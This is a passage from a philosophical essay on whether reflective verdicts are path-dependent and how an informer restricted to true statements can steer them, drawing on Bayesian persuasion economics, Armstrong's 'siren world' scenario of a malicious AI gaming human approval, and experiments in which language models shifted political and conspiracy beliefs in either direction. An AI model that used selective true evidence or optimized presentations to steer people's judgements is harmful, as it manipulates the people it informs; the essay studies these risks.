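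Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used simulations based on a formal model to test how far reflective equilibrium brings differing views together. The model increased agreement but did not produce unique results. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one position, but not just any position. Groups may struggle to reach even this much agreement. In the model from *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023), every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community seldom converged on a small number of equilibria, even under many constraints on how its members deliberated.

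Real people might never reach a fixed point. A forum comment from January 2013, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, suggests that a person's conclusions could keep changing as they reconsidered the same arguments. The proof that the process stops depends on a fixed list of possible positions and a fixed way of scoring them, but people keep thinking of new principles and changing how much they care about simplicity.

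Some philosophers have never expected a single result. David Lewis, whom Baumberger and Brun quote in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, thought that philosophers should find out what equilibria there are and left it to each person to come to rest at one of them.

### Reasons to expect agreement anyway

These arguments show only that the theories leave open whether fully informed people would disagree, not that they would. There are good reasons to think that the verdicts reached by different paths would be more similar at the end than partway.

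One reason to think a fully informed person would reach a single verdict is that much path dependence comes from what people have not yet learned, and that part disappears once they have learned everything.

Firth's fully informed observer would also know what they would have concluded after learning things in another order. Someone who approves of the switch but knows they would have condemned it after starting with the push has a reason to reconsider. If they find that one order hid something important, they can correct for it. This seems to me an advantage of the fully informed self over any actual person. It helps less when the path has changed a person's standards. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns most altruistic readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. A fully informed egoist would know that the novel had changed him, and might be glad that it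 had.

Carlsmith thinks a person's possible idealized selves may agree widely even if they do not fully converge. Hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so a person who did these things now would be making a mistake. He also gives a reason to doubt that these selves would agree on much more. Many people who define value by an idealized self accept David Hume's view that facts alone cannot tell anyone what to want for its own sake. They should therefore expect complete information to leave a person with much the same conflicts between things wanted for their own sake.

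Brandt had found what looked like a disagreement of this kind. In his 1959 book *Ethical Theory*, he reported that Hopi people he had interviewed in Arizona saw little wrong with children playing roughly with captive birds, which often died. He looked for a belief about birds that would explain this, such as that they feel no pain, but found none. But interviews cannot show that two groups share every relevant belief, and neither group was fully informed.

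Some people think they can't lose by betting on convergence. If all paths lead to the same place, following one is a gain, and if they don't, no destination was better than any other. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that this is a good bet only for someone who does not yet know what they value. Someone with firm convictions and the same evidence about convergence could lose those convictions to a process whose result was arbitrary.

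### What to say when the paths disagree

Two admissible paths can lead the same person to different verdicts. One of the two courses on miasma, for example, leads to "yes" and the other to "no". We could say at least five things about such a case.

An account could try to get a single verdict by stipulating one procedure. It might require every asker to learn first what the old doctors were responding to, and then why the vapour theory was wrong. If every asker then answers yes, the question is closed. But another account could require the opposite order, and everyone who followed it might answer no.

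Carlsmith considers three possible grounds for preferring one procedure. The first is the world itself. Scientists value simple theories partly because such theories have often turned out to be true, but no independent truth about value is available to test a procedure against. The second is what the person already endorses. Most people have never endorsed any procedure for forming their values, though, and their choice might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. Whatever they chose would also escape criticism, because it would be the standard for criticizing everything else. The third is what the person would endorse after becoming better informed. This is circular, because it leaves open how they became better informed, and almost any procedure could pass the test. For example, someone who has just taken the first course on miasma will probably recommend that course.

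Adding more checks does not solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines defining value as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies approving every step. He then asks why it should not be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Stipulating a procedure looks better when people agree on it before anyone knows what it will produce. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in an online AI alignment guide, describes two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither will let the other program a figure into a machine, but both can accept a machine that works out the mass from the evidence. Two askers could likewise agree in advance to hear the history first. That would be a fair way to break a tie, but it wouldn't tend to find a correct answer, as the scientists' method does.

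**An informer could assert only what every admissible path supports.** The askers can agree that germs passed from guest to guest, that foul vapours did not make anyone ill, and that germs caused most of the illness that doctors blamed on miasma. The informer would say these things and refuse to say whether miasma was present. Supervaluationism, a theory in the philosophy of language, treats vague words in a similar way. It counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. An odd consequence is that "either there was miasma at the party or there was not" is true, although neither half is true.

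This approach endorses only the answers that all the paths share, so it becomes less informative as the set of admissible paths grows. Suppose each path leads to an eccentric answer on a random 1 percent of questions. With 100 paths, all of them would lead to the same sensible answer on only about 37 percent of questions, and with 500 paths, on less than 1 percent. An account can instead require agreement on nearly all paths, but then it needs a way to count them.

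In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely capable AI system should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He did not assume that this would always have a definite answer, and he defined three ways the extrapolation could fall short. Spread is how random or unpredictable the extrapolation is, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

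An informer could use all three to answer the question about the party. "Sixty courses in a hundred would lead you to say yes" describes the spread. Some muddled askers object, when they hear "yes", that the doctors were wrong about the vapours, and when they hear "no", that the doctors had noticed something real. Either answer would be at a short or medium distance, because it could be understood after a few hours' teaching.

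When spread is high, Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the combined spread and muddle are too great, an early version should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. In his original scheme, the wishes of remote future selves count more as warnings than as instructions. If those selves had an 80 percent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons no one today could understand, the system should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. While revising the essay, he decided that these rules about influence might not belong in the system's starting procedure, and that people might adopt them later.

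The asker learns more from a report of how verdicts vary across paths than from silence, but that report depends on how likely each path is. If the informer samples school textbooks, perhaps nine in ten will include the claim that science refuted miasma, whereas if it samples seminars in the history of medicine, perhaps most will be kinder to the old doctors. The informer could weight each path by how likely the asker would be to follow it in their own reading, but consulting the informer changes those probabilities, and somebody may already have influenced them.

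Yudkowsky admits that enough spread would make his proposal unworkable. He also thinks that different reasonable starting definitions of an extrapolated wish might settle into different stable end points. He accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live, so he is relying on his present judgement of what counts as one. Arbital's answer to incoherence is to act only where wishes agree. People would agree that they don't want a rogue AI system to destroy them, even if they disagree about pizza toppings. Arbital also gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help would be to teach them about circular preferences and ask again. If their answer varied wildly with the explanation, the helper could fall back on something simpler, such as letting them pick their own toppings.

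**The person could choose which path to trust.** Carlsmith ends up close to this view, suggesting that people treat their idealized selves as advisors, none of whom has the final word. The altruist who knows that the novel would make him an egoist still has to decide whether to read it. If Carlsmith learned that his idealized self would be a villain, he could take this as one more fact about himself and reject the villain.

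The informer could show the asker both courses on miasma and both verdicts, and ask which to adopt. Someone reading her great-grandfather's medical diary might prefer "yes", because she could then understand him as describing real outbreaks. Someone writing a leaflet about ventilation might prefer "no". Each would choose according to what they wanted the word for.

But the comparison is itself a path, because someone has to put one course first and the order could influence the choice. And if choosing a verdict makes it right, the person cannot choose wrongly. This gives up one of the main attractions of idealized selves, which is that they explain how people can be mistaken about what they value. Carlsmith accepts that some choices have to create a standard instead of following one. He expects such choices to differ from picking at random, since the person is not indifferent between the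 options, but says he has no worked-out account of how they differ. I think this is the most honest of the five responses for questions about a person's own life. It is less suitable when the choice affects others, because they have not agreed to live with whatever the chooser decides to value.

One response is to deny that the question of whether miasma was "really" there has an answer. Once everyone knows about the germs, the vapours and the guests, there is arguably nothing left to find out. People can talk about germs instead and lose little, because the word "germs" serves every purpose for which anyone needed "miasma". An opponent could reply that a correct theory of reference would settle the matter, in which case one of the people asking is wrong whether or not anyone can prove it.

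It would be a mistake to generalize from this case. Disagreement between paths on one question gives no reason to deny that there are answers to questions on which the paths agree, so the denial has to be justified separately for each question. Denying that there is an answer is also a much bigger problem with moral questions, because often no replacement word is available. Suppose two equally good courses of instruction lead the same person to opposite conclusions about whether an alien form of life has moral value. Someone may be right to say that the question has no answer, but they still have to decide whether to build a mine where the aliens live. If they build it because nothing showed that the aliens matter, they have acted just as they would have if the answer had been no.

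## Can someone who says only true things choose the verdict?

Suppose a mining company wants a planning committee to approve a mine where aliens live. The company has ten true findings about the aliens and can show committee members as many as it likes, in any order. That gives it 9,864,101 possible presentations, including showing nothing. If it can word each finding in two equally accurate ways, it has about 6.1 billion.

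Each presentation would change the members who saw it, so the company can't try them all and has to predict the responses. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that the amount of computation brains or machines need to generate persuasive messages helps determine when and how people persuade one another. A press officer might think through twenty presentations in a week. A system that could predict a member's response to a thousand presentations a second would get through all 9,864,101 in under three hours, and the 6.1 billion in about ten weeks.

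Having many presentations to choose from helps the company only if some lead to different verdicts. That depends partly on what the listener infers from the company's choice. Economists have worked out how much an informer can achieve when the listener makes that inference perfectly.

### Persuading a perfect reasoner

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report everything he finds.

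If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He does best with an investigation that points to every guilty defendant and to three in seven innocent ones. For example, he might order a blood-group test, knowing that the culprit's group is common enough to match that many innocent people, and not order a DNA test. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones match, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A match raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, which is enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows that the other 40 are innocent.

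The judge understands all of this, including why the prosecutor chose the test, yet she convicts 60 of every 100 defendants while knowing that 70 are innocent. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor can't do better because a Bayesian's expected later probability must equal her present one. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so any spread of final beliefs with the right average can result from some investigation. If a listener starts at probability p and acts only at t or above, no informer can get her to act more than a fraction p/t of the time. If the judge demanded a probability of 0.9, the prosecutor could win at most a third of his cases. If she also started at 0.01, he could win about one in ninety. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no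 other form of communication would gain him more, including seeing all the evidence first and then choosing what to reveal.

Under this constraint, an informer cannot raise a perfect reasoner's average confidence, but he can exploit the threshold at which her confidence becomes a "yes". This lets him influence how often she says yes over many cases without choosing the verdict in any one of them, since whether a particular innocent defendant goes to prison, for example, depends on the defendant's blood group.

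### Listeners who forget what they did not see

Kamenica (2019) stresses that the theory concerns listeners who understand how the information came about. A prosecutor can get more convictions from a judge who doesn't. Suppose he has the results of ten independent tests, each of which points to guilt two times in three if the defendant is guilty and one time in three if the defendant is innocent. Whenever at least three results point to guilt, he shows the judge three of them. About 70% of innocent defendants will have at least three such results. If the judge takes the results at face value, each doubles the odds of guilt, so her probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.77 and she convicts. The prosecutor can get about 79% of all defendants convicted this way, well above the 60% ceiling.

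A judge who remembers that the prosecutor picked the worst three of ten tests would reason that most innocent defendants could look like this. Her probability of guilt would rise only to 0.38, and she would acquit. If the prosecutor had fifty tests to choose from, nearly every defendant would have three bad results, and the judge would learn almost nothing from seeing them.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested which of these judges people resemble. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about how this worked correctly before they could start.

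Suppose the six numbers are 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, so the true average is 100. Someone who sees 130 first guesses high, and then sees 110, 150 and perhaps 90. Those four numbers average 120. The two missing numbers must be low, and the best guess for each is about 70, so the best estimate of the overall average is 103. Someone who sees 70 first guesses low, and then sees 50, 90 and perhaps 110. Those four average 80, and the best estimate is 97. A person who averages only the visible numbers therefore ends at 120 or 80, depending on which number came first.

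Many participants ignored the numbers they could not see. Among those with a stable method, 87% either allowed for the missing numbers exactly or ignored them completely. A comparison group, which saw a typical value on screen in place of each missing number, was much less biased. Enke found that making the numbers more complicated increased the neglect, even though people then worked on the problem for longer. A short reminder to consider the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half. Evidently most of these people could correct for selection but did not think of it. This is discouraging for a long course of instruction, where a learner has many other things to think about, but it suggests that brief reminders could help.

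### Silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published analyses that suggest the opposite. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, which they can display or hide but not fake. Customers pay according to the grade they expect. If every restaurant hid its grade, customers would expect a 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 would gain by displaying theirs. Customers would then expect a silent restaurant to have a 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so those with a 3 would display theirs too. The average among the silent would drop to 1.5, and the 2s would follow. Customers would then know that any silent restaurant has a 1. Economists call this unravelling. Each restaurant tells only the truth and wants customers to think as well of it as possible, yet customers learn every grade.

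Such a sceptical listener would leave the informer no choice over the verdict. But the argument holds only if the customer knows that the restaurant has a grade, that it could display the grade at no cost, and which way it wants to push her. If half the restaurants had never been inspected, and customers couldn't tell which, restaurants with a 1 or 2 could hide among them. The expected grade of a silent restaurant would then be about 2.6, so those with a 1 or 2 would do better to stay silent. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) trace models of how such concealment can persist to Ronald Dye's 1985 work.

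The argument also assumes that the informer can show everything. If the mining company has a thousand findings and only an hour with the committee, it has to leave most of them out, so omitting a particular finding doesn't show that it is unfavourable. Milgrom's paper also shows that when an informer can reveal only some of the evidence, one stable outcome is that he reveals the most favourable items and the listener discounts them accordingly.

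Real listeners are less sceptical than unravelling requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a simple version of the game. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted this accurately, and they withheld more when they expected it to work.

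Farina and colleagues ran an experiment comparing withholding evidence with selecting it. A sender could show up to one or three pieces of evidence, and had either exactly that many, 10 or 50 to choose from. Senders who could show everything mostly hid the bad items. Those with 10 or 50 items almost always showed as many as they were allowed, but picked the best ones. Receivers became more sceptical as the number of items grew, but not sceptical enough. They misjudged hidden and selected evidence by similar amounts, and selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. A law requiring the sender to show exactly three items would accomplish little when he has fifty to choose from, since he would have shown three anyway.

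A minority of the senders in Farina and colleagues' study behaved better than the theory predicts. When the truth was unfavourable to them, they chose not to show real evidence that would have made a good impression, even though they stood to gain from showing it. Some informers, then, treat misleading people with true evidence as something like lying. Because of these senders, receivers could learn more from senders than the theory allows.

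Two other experiments found receivers less sceptical than they should be. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more bad news, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they revealed only one, but receivers did not become more suspicious. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a game in which a researcher could secretly choose which sample to test before seeking an evaluator's approval. In theory this power sometimes hurts the researcher, because a wary evaluator discounts everything he presents, but in the experiment he always gained from it.

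*Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigns that use personal data to choose what to tell each person, and shows that this can benefit both the speaker and the listener. For example, a car buyer who cares only about fuel economy is better off hearing about fuel economy. An informer who knows what matters to a committee member could use that knowledge in the same way, or to decide what to leave out.

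### When a feeble argument backfires

A listener who expects a speaker to present the best evidence available can learn a lot from weak evidence. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, who saw very little, a juror may become less confident of guilt than if the prosecutor had called nobody, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, and explanations that ignore the speaker's motives treat it as a quirk in how people update their beliefs.

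*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) used a game to test whether weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less. A contestant can show a judge one of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and wins if the judge decides that the five average over 5 inches. Suppose he shows a 6-inch stick. At face value, that is slight evidence that the sticks are long. But if he always shows his longest, the other four are between 1 and 6 inches and average about 3.5, so all five average about 4. On that assumption, even a 7-inch stick counts slightly against him.

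Barnett and colleagues first asked 723 people which stick they would expect such a contestant to show, and then had them act as the judge. Two thirds expected the longest stick. After seeing weak evidence, their average judgement was 35 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the evidence backfired. The remaining third stayed at 50. This supports the idea that the effect comes from reasoning about the speaker, but people's own answers determined their group, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Being asked about the contestant first may also have made people think more about his motives.

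The effect does not require an error, or even a speaker who is trying to persuade. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that weak evidence for a claim can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief in it, even if the only distortion is that researchers do not report some of their results. For example, if a large trial would have been easy to run, a lone small study in favour of a drug may suggest that somebody ran the large trial and it failed.

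This sort of scepticism protects listeners who know what the informer wants, but it can mislead those who are wrong about it. If committee members expect the aliens' advocate to make the best case available, the mining company could mislead them by choosing an advocate who offers only one true but weak argument, since they would infer that no stronger one exists. Barnett and colleagues note that a speaker who foresees the listener's suspicion may avoid the strongest arguments to look neutral, and that the listener may then trust a selection that was just as deliberate.

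### Explaining what the listener already knows

An informer can also change a listener's mind without adding or leaving out any evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer interpretations of facts that everyone has already seen. Each interpretation, which they call a model, specifies how probable those facts would have been under each hypothesis. They assume that people prefer whichever model makes the known facts most probable, given their prior beliefs.

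Suppose a judge thinks the probability that a defendant is guilty is 0.3, and she knows the times of four phone calls he made on the night of the crime. In fact the calls had nothing to do with the crime, and that exact pattern had a 1 in 50 chance of occurring whether he was guilty or not. The prosecutor argues that a guilty man would certainly have made those calls, while an innocent man would have made them only one time in 21. Under the prosecutor's model, the calls had a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/21, or one third. The judge adopts this model because it fits the calls much better than a probability of 1 in 50 does, and her probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

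The prosecutor does face a trade-off, because the more a model changes the judge's mind, the less well it can fit the facts. To raise her belief in the defendant's guilt from 0.3 to q, a model can give the facts a probability of at most 0.3/q, which is 0.6 when q is 0.5 and one third when q is 0.9. The same fraction limited how often his investigation could succeed. Here it limits only how well his model can fit, and the model will succeed against every defendant whose calls have no better explanation. Even the true model fits a coincidence poorly, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a wrong model often beats the true one because it fits better. People who have heard the true model can therefore still be badly misled, most of all when it fits poorly.

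The defence could use the same calls to lower the judge's probability of guilt to 0.1, by arguing that an innocent man was bound to make them and a guilty man would have made them about one time in four. If only one lawyer speaks, he chooses the verdict. If both speak, the judge prefers the defence's model, which gives the calls a probability of 0.78. If the prosecutor replies with a model that fits better, it can raise her estimate to at most 0.39. Each side has an incentive to improve its fit until both say the calls were bound to happen whether or not the man was guilty, which leaves her at 0.3. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition tends to neutralize the data. That helps when the data are noise, but it would neutralize real evidence too. In a later paper on people who exchange interpretations within a group, they find that for many kinds of network the group reacts less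 to new information than its members would alone.

A persuader can even supply the interpretation before knowing what the listener will see. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies persuaders who offer several models in advance and don't control which facts reach the listener. A quack might tell a patient that feeling better will show the tonic is working, and that feeling worse will show it is driving the illness out. The patient's confidence in the tonic then grows either way, because he changes models depending on how he feels. A Bayesian with a single model could not gain confidence from both outcomes, since her possible later beliefs have to average to her present one.

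The prosecutor's claim that a guilty man would certainly have made the calls is false, so an informer restricted to true statements could not make it. But the informer could say that a guilty man would have had every reason to make them, which may well be true, and leave the judge to infer the false claim.

Teachers supply interpretations, usually in good faith. In the miasma example, both courses can use the same records of doctors who noticed illness spreading through crowded rooms, and differ only in how they interpret them. In an appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion on the listener into what she gains by moving from her own model to the true one, and what she then gains or loses by moving from the true one to the persuader's. This is a good way to judge a teacher whose subject has a true model. In disputes over what a word meant or what has moral value,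 people may disagree about which model is true, and both courses fit the records well.

### What assent shows after a search

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined a malicious AI system that can only design future worlds and submit them for human approval. He argued that it would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible to anyone inspecting it but hides terrible things in details too complicated for them to check. He added that siren worlds are among the possible worlds, so a thorough enough search for whatever people approve of most might find one even without a malicious designer. He also described "marketing worlds", which hide nothing terrible but are better at seeming good than at being good. A happy world would score lower than one in which everybody constantly announces their happiness, because happy people don't normally do that.

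The same reasoning applies to presentations. Suppose one committee member would approve the mine after 90% of the possible presentations, and another after only 1%. If the company chooses a presentation at random, the first member is 90 times as likely to approve, so approval is strong evidence that most presentations would have led to it. If the company can predict the effect of 100 random presentations and use one that works, it will almost always get the first member's approval and has a 63% chance of getting the second's. With 1,000 presentations to choose from, it will almost always get both. Approval then shows only that at least one presentation works. Failure becomes much more informative, because if none of the 1,000 would work, hardly any of the possible presentations can.

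A member who knew about the search could allow for it, as the sceptical judge allowed for the seven tests she did not see. However hard the company searched, the beliefs of a perfect reasoner who knew its methods would still average out to her starting belief. So Armstrong's argument applies mainly to listeners who don't know about the search or who forget it.

It also depends on what makes a presentation persuasive. Suppose each presentation's appeal is the sum of its merit and its salesmanship, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. The most appealing of 100 presentations then has merit about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the most appealing of ten million has merit more than 3.5 above it. A larger search makes the listener overestimate the merit by more, but it still finds a better presentation. The search becomes dangerous when a few rare presentations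 can win on salesmanship alone. Suppose that among a million presentations, 1,000 persuade people because they are sound and one persuades people even more strongly because it exploits some weakness. Choosing the most persuasive of the million always selects the bad one. Choosing the most persuasive of a random 5,000 is much safer, because that sample has a 99% chance of including a sound one and only a 0.5% chance of including the bad one.

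Armstrong therefore recommended searching less, or settling for something good enough instead of the best. Critics replied that shrinking the search does not by itself improve the proportion of good options in it. That is true in the example, where bad presentations are one in a million before and after. The recommendation helps because the company no longer picks out the most extreme presentation. But a limited search has to be large enough to find a sound presentation, and nobody can say how large that is without knowing how common sound and bad presentations are.

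None of this matters much when listeners can check the answer. However long someone searches, they won't find a presentation that convinces a careful accountant of a false total, so her agreement remains good evidence. Committee members can't check whether the aliens matter morally, and their approval of the mine would be much better evidence if they knew how many presentations the company had considered before choosing the one they saw.

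## How far can AI systems move a person's considered judgement?

The mining company's search depended on a system that could predict how each committee member would respond to a thousand presentations. Experiments so far are more modest. They measure how far an AI system can move someone's opinion in a ten- or fifteen-minute conversation, and some check weeks or months later how much of the change remains.

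### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Their opinions moved by 9.4 points on average compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People who had disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points.

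The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. That instruction shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive, and it worked better than telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Giving the models a person's initial opinion and reasons, or training them on details such as age and party, added only about 0.4 points. An informer may therefore be able to push people towards a chosen verdict while knowing little about them individually.

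Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a small version of the company's search. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind, and had it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. The commercial models' candidates may have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

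Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive conditions tended to be the least accurate. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. If so, an informer who kept to the truth might lose little persuasive power on political questions, where each side has plenty of true claims to choose from.

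*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people. In typed conversations lasting about 14 minutes, a human or an AI tried to win participants over to one of ten British policies. The humans included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the policies they expected to argue for best, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The table shows how far each group moved participants, compared with a neutral chat, and how many points further the AI systems moved them.

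| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but it did not make them reliably more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human length and speed, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

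A listener who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes hears one every 23 seconds and has no time to check them. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In another experiment, the AI also raised more in donations than professional canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

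### The same method in both directions

The 2026 study assigned only one side to each policy, so its results show that conversation can move people, but not that it could have moved them in either direction on the same policy. Research on conspiracy theories comes closer to testing path dependence.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a language model answered that evidence in a live conversation. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. The result surprised many researchers, who had assumed such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence.

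To find out what made the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one element at a time in experiments with 2,193 Americans. It made little difference whether participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, or whether the researchers presented the conversation as a debate or told the AI to inform rather than persuade. Halving the length of the AI's replies didn't matter much either. The effect also held up when a single message tailored to the participant replaced the conversation. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially.

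People seem to respond to reasons rather than to a chatbot's manner, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on reflective verdicts. But participants judge for themselves what sounds like a reason, and an AI system can supply things that sound like reasons for either side.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The first of four studies had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief started at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points after a conversation in favour of the theory and fell by 12.1 after one against it. Two similar groups therefore ended at averages of about 69 and 43. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced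 nearly the same results. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

Most accounts of reflective verdicts would exclude these paths, because about a quarter of the claims in favour of the theories were false. In another study with 818 people, the researchers therefore told the model to use only accurate arguments. The conversations against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, while those in favour raised it by only 4.6. The effect of the conversations in favour shrank partly because the model failed to support the theory in about 15% of them, often arguing against it instead. When it did support the theory, its effect was about 64% of what it was without the instruction.

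The remaining gap of more than 15 points comes closest to showing experimentally that selecting true statements can lead people to different conclusions, though about 6% of the claims in favour of the theories were still false. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model misled people by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

The instruction to be accurate helped the side arguing against the theories more, because about 90% of the theories were false. People arguing for a false theory run out of good true claims sooner than people arguing against it. Limiting an informer to accurate statements can therefore narrow the range of verdicts on factual questions and shift it towards the truth. There is no reason to expect the same shift on whether the aliens near the mine have moral value, because both sides could argue at length without saying anything false.

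People differed in how easily the AI could move them. Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between the two conversations was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction.

After the conversation in favour of the theory, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first study, their belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started, compared with 12 points below for participants who heard only the case against. Hearing the case for the theory first may have had a lasting effect, although the corrections differed from the original arguments against the theory in other ways. The researchers did not test the case against a theory followed by the case for it, which would have helped to show whether people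 were following the better argument or the latest one.

People's private beliefs also moved more easily than what they would say in public. In the final study, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after they heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when others might see them spread something false.

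### From a quick opinion to a reflective verdict

Shifts in political opinion mostly fade. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision made about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

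These figures suggest that most of the loss happens early. If 40% of the shift survived each month, about 1% would remain after five months. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and the surviving 1.9 points could be anything from 0.4 to 3.3. The effects of the conspiracy conversations faded less, perhaps because a specific rebuttal of someone's own evidence is easier to remember than a general case for a policy.

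This fading shows that most of the shifts weren't settled judgements, but it doesn't show that a person's reflective verdict is safe from such influence. By the follow-ups, the participants had returned to their ordinary lives and forgotten most of what they heard, whereas someone going through extended instruction would have notes and would meet the arguments again. The follow-ups don't show whether the opinions would have lasted if the participants had kept studying.

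The conversations also differed from reflection in ways that probably made them more persuasive. Each presented one side, and nobody challenged the claims or gave participants time to look them up. The AI's lead over human persuaders depended on how much it could write in a few minutes, so it might shrink over several weeks, when a human tutor could present as many facts. The lead was also slightly smaller with participants who already knew more about the issue.

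Other differences could make the effect larger. A course of instruction contains many conversations, and one informer might lead all of them. As a toy calculation, suppose that each monthly conversation moved a person by 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated shift survived until the next one. The total shift, measured just after each conversation, would level off near 17 points. Real effects might shrink with repetition, or grow as the person came to think in the informer's terms.

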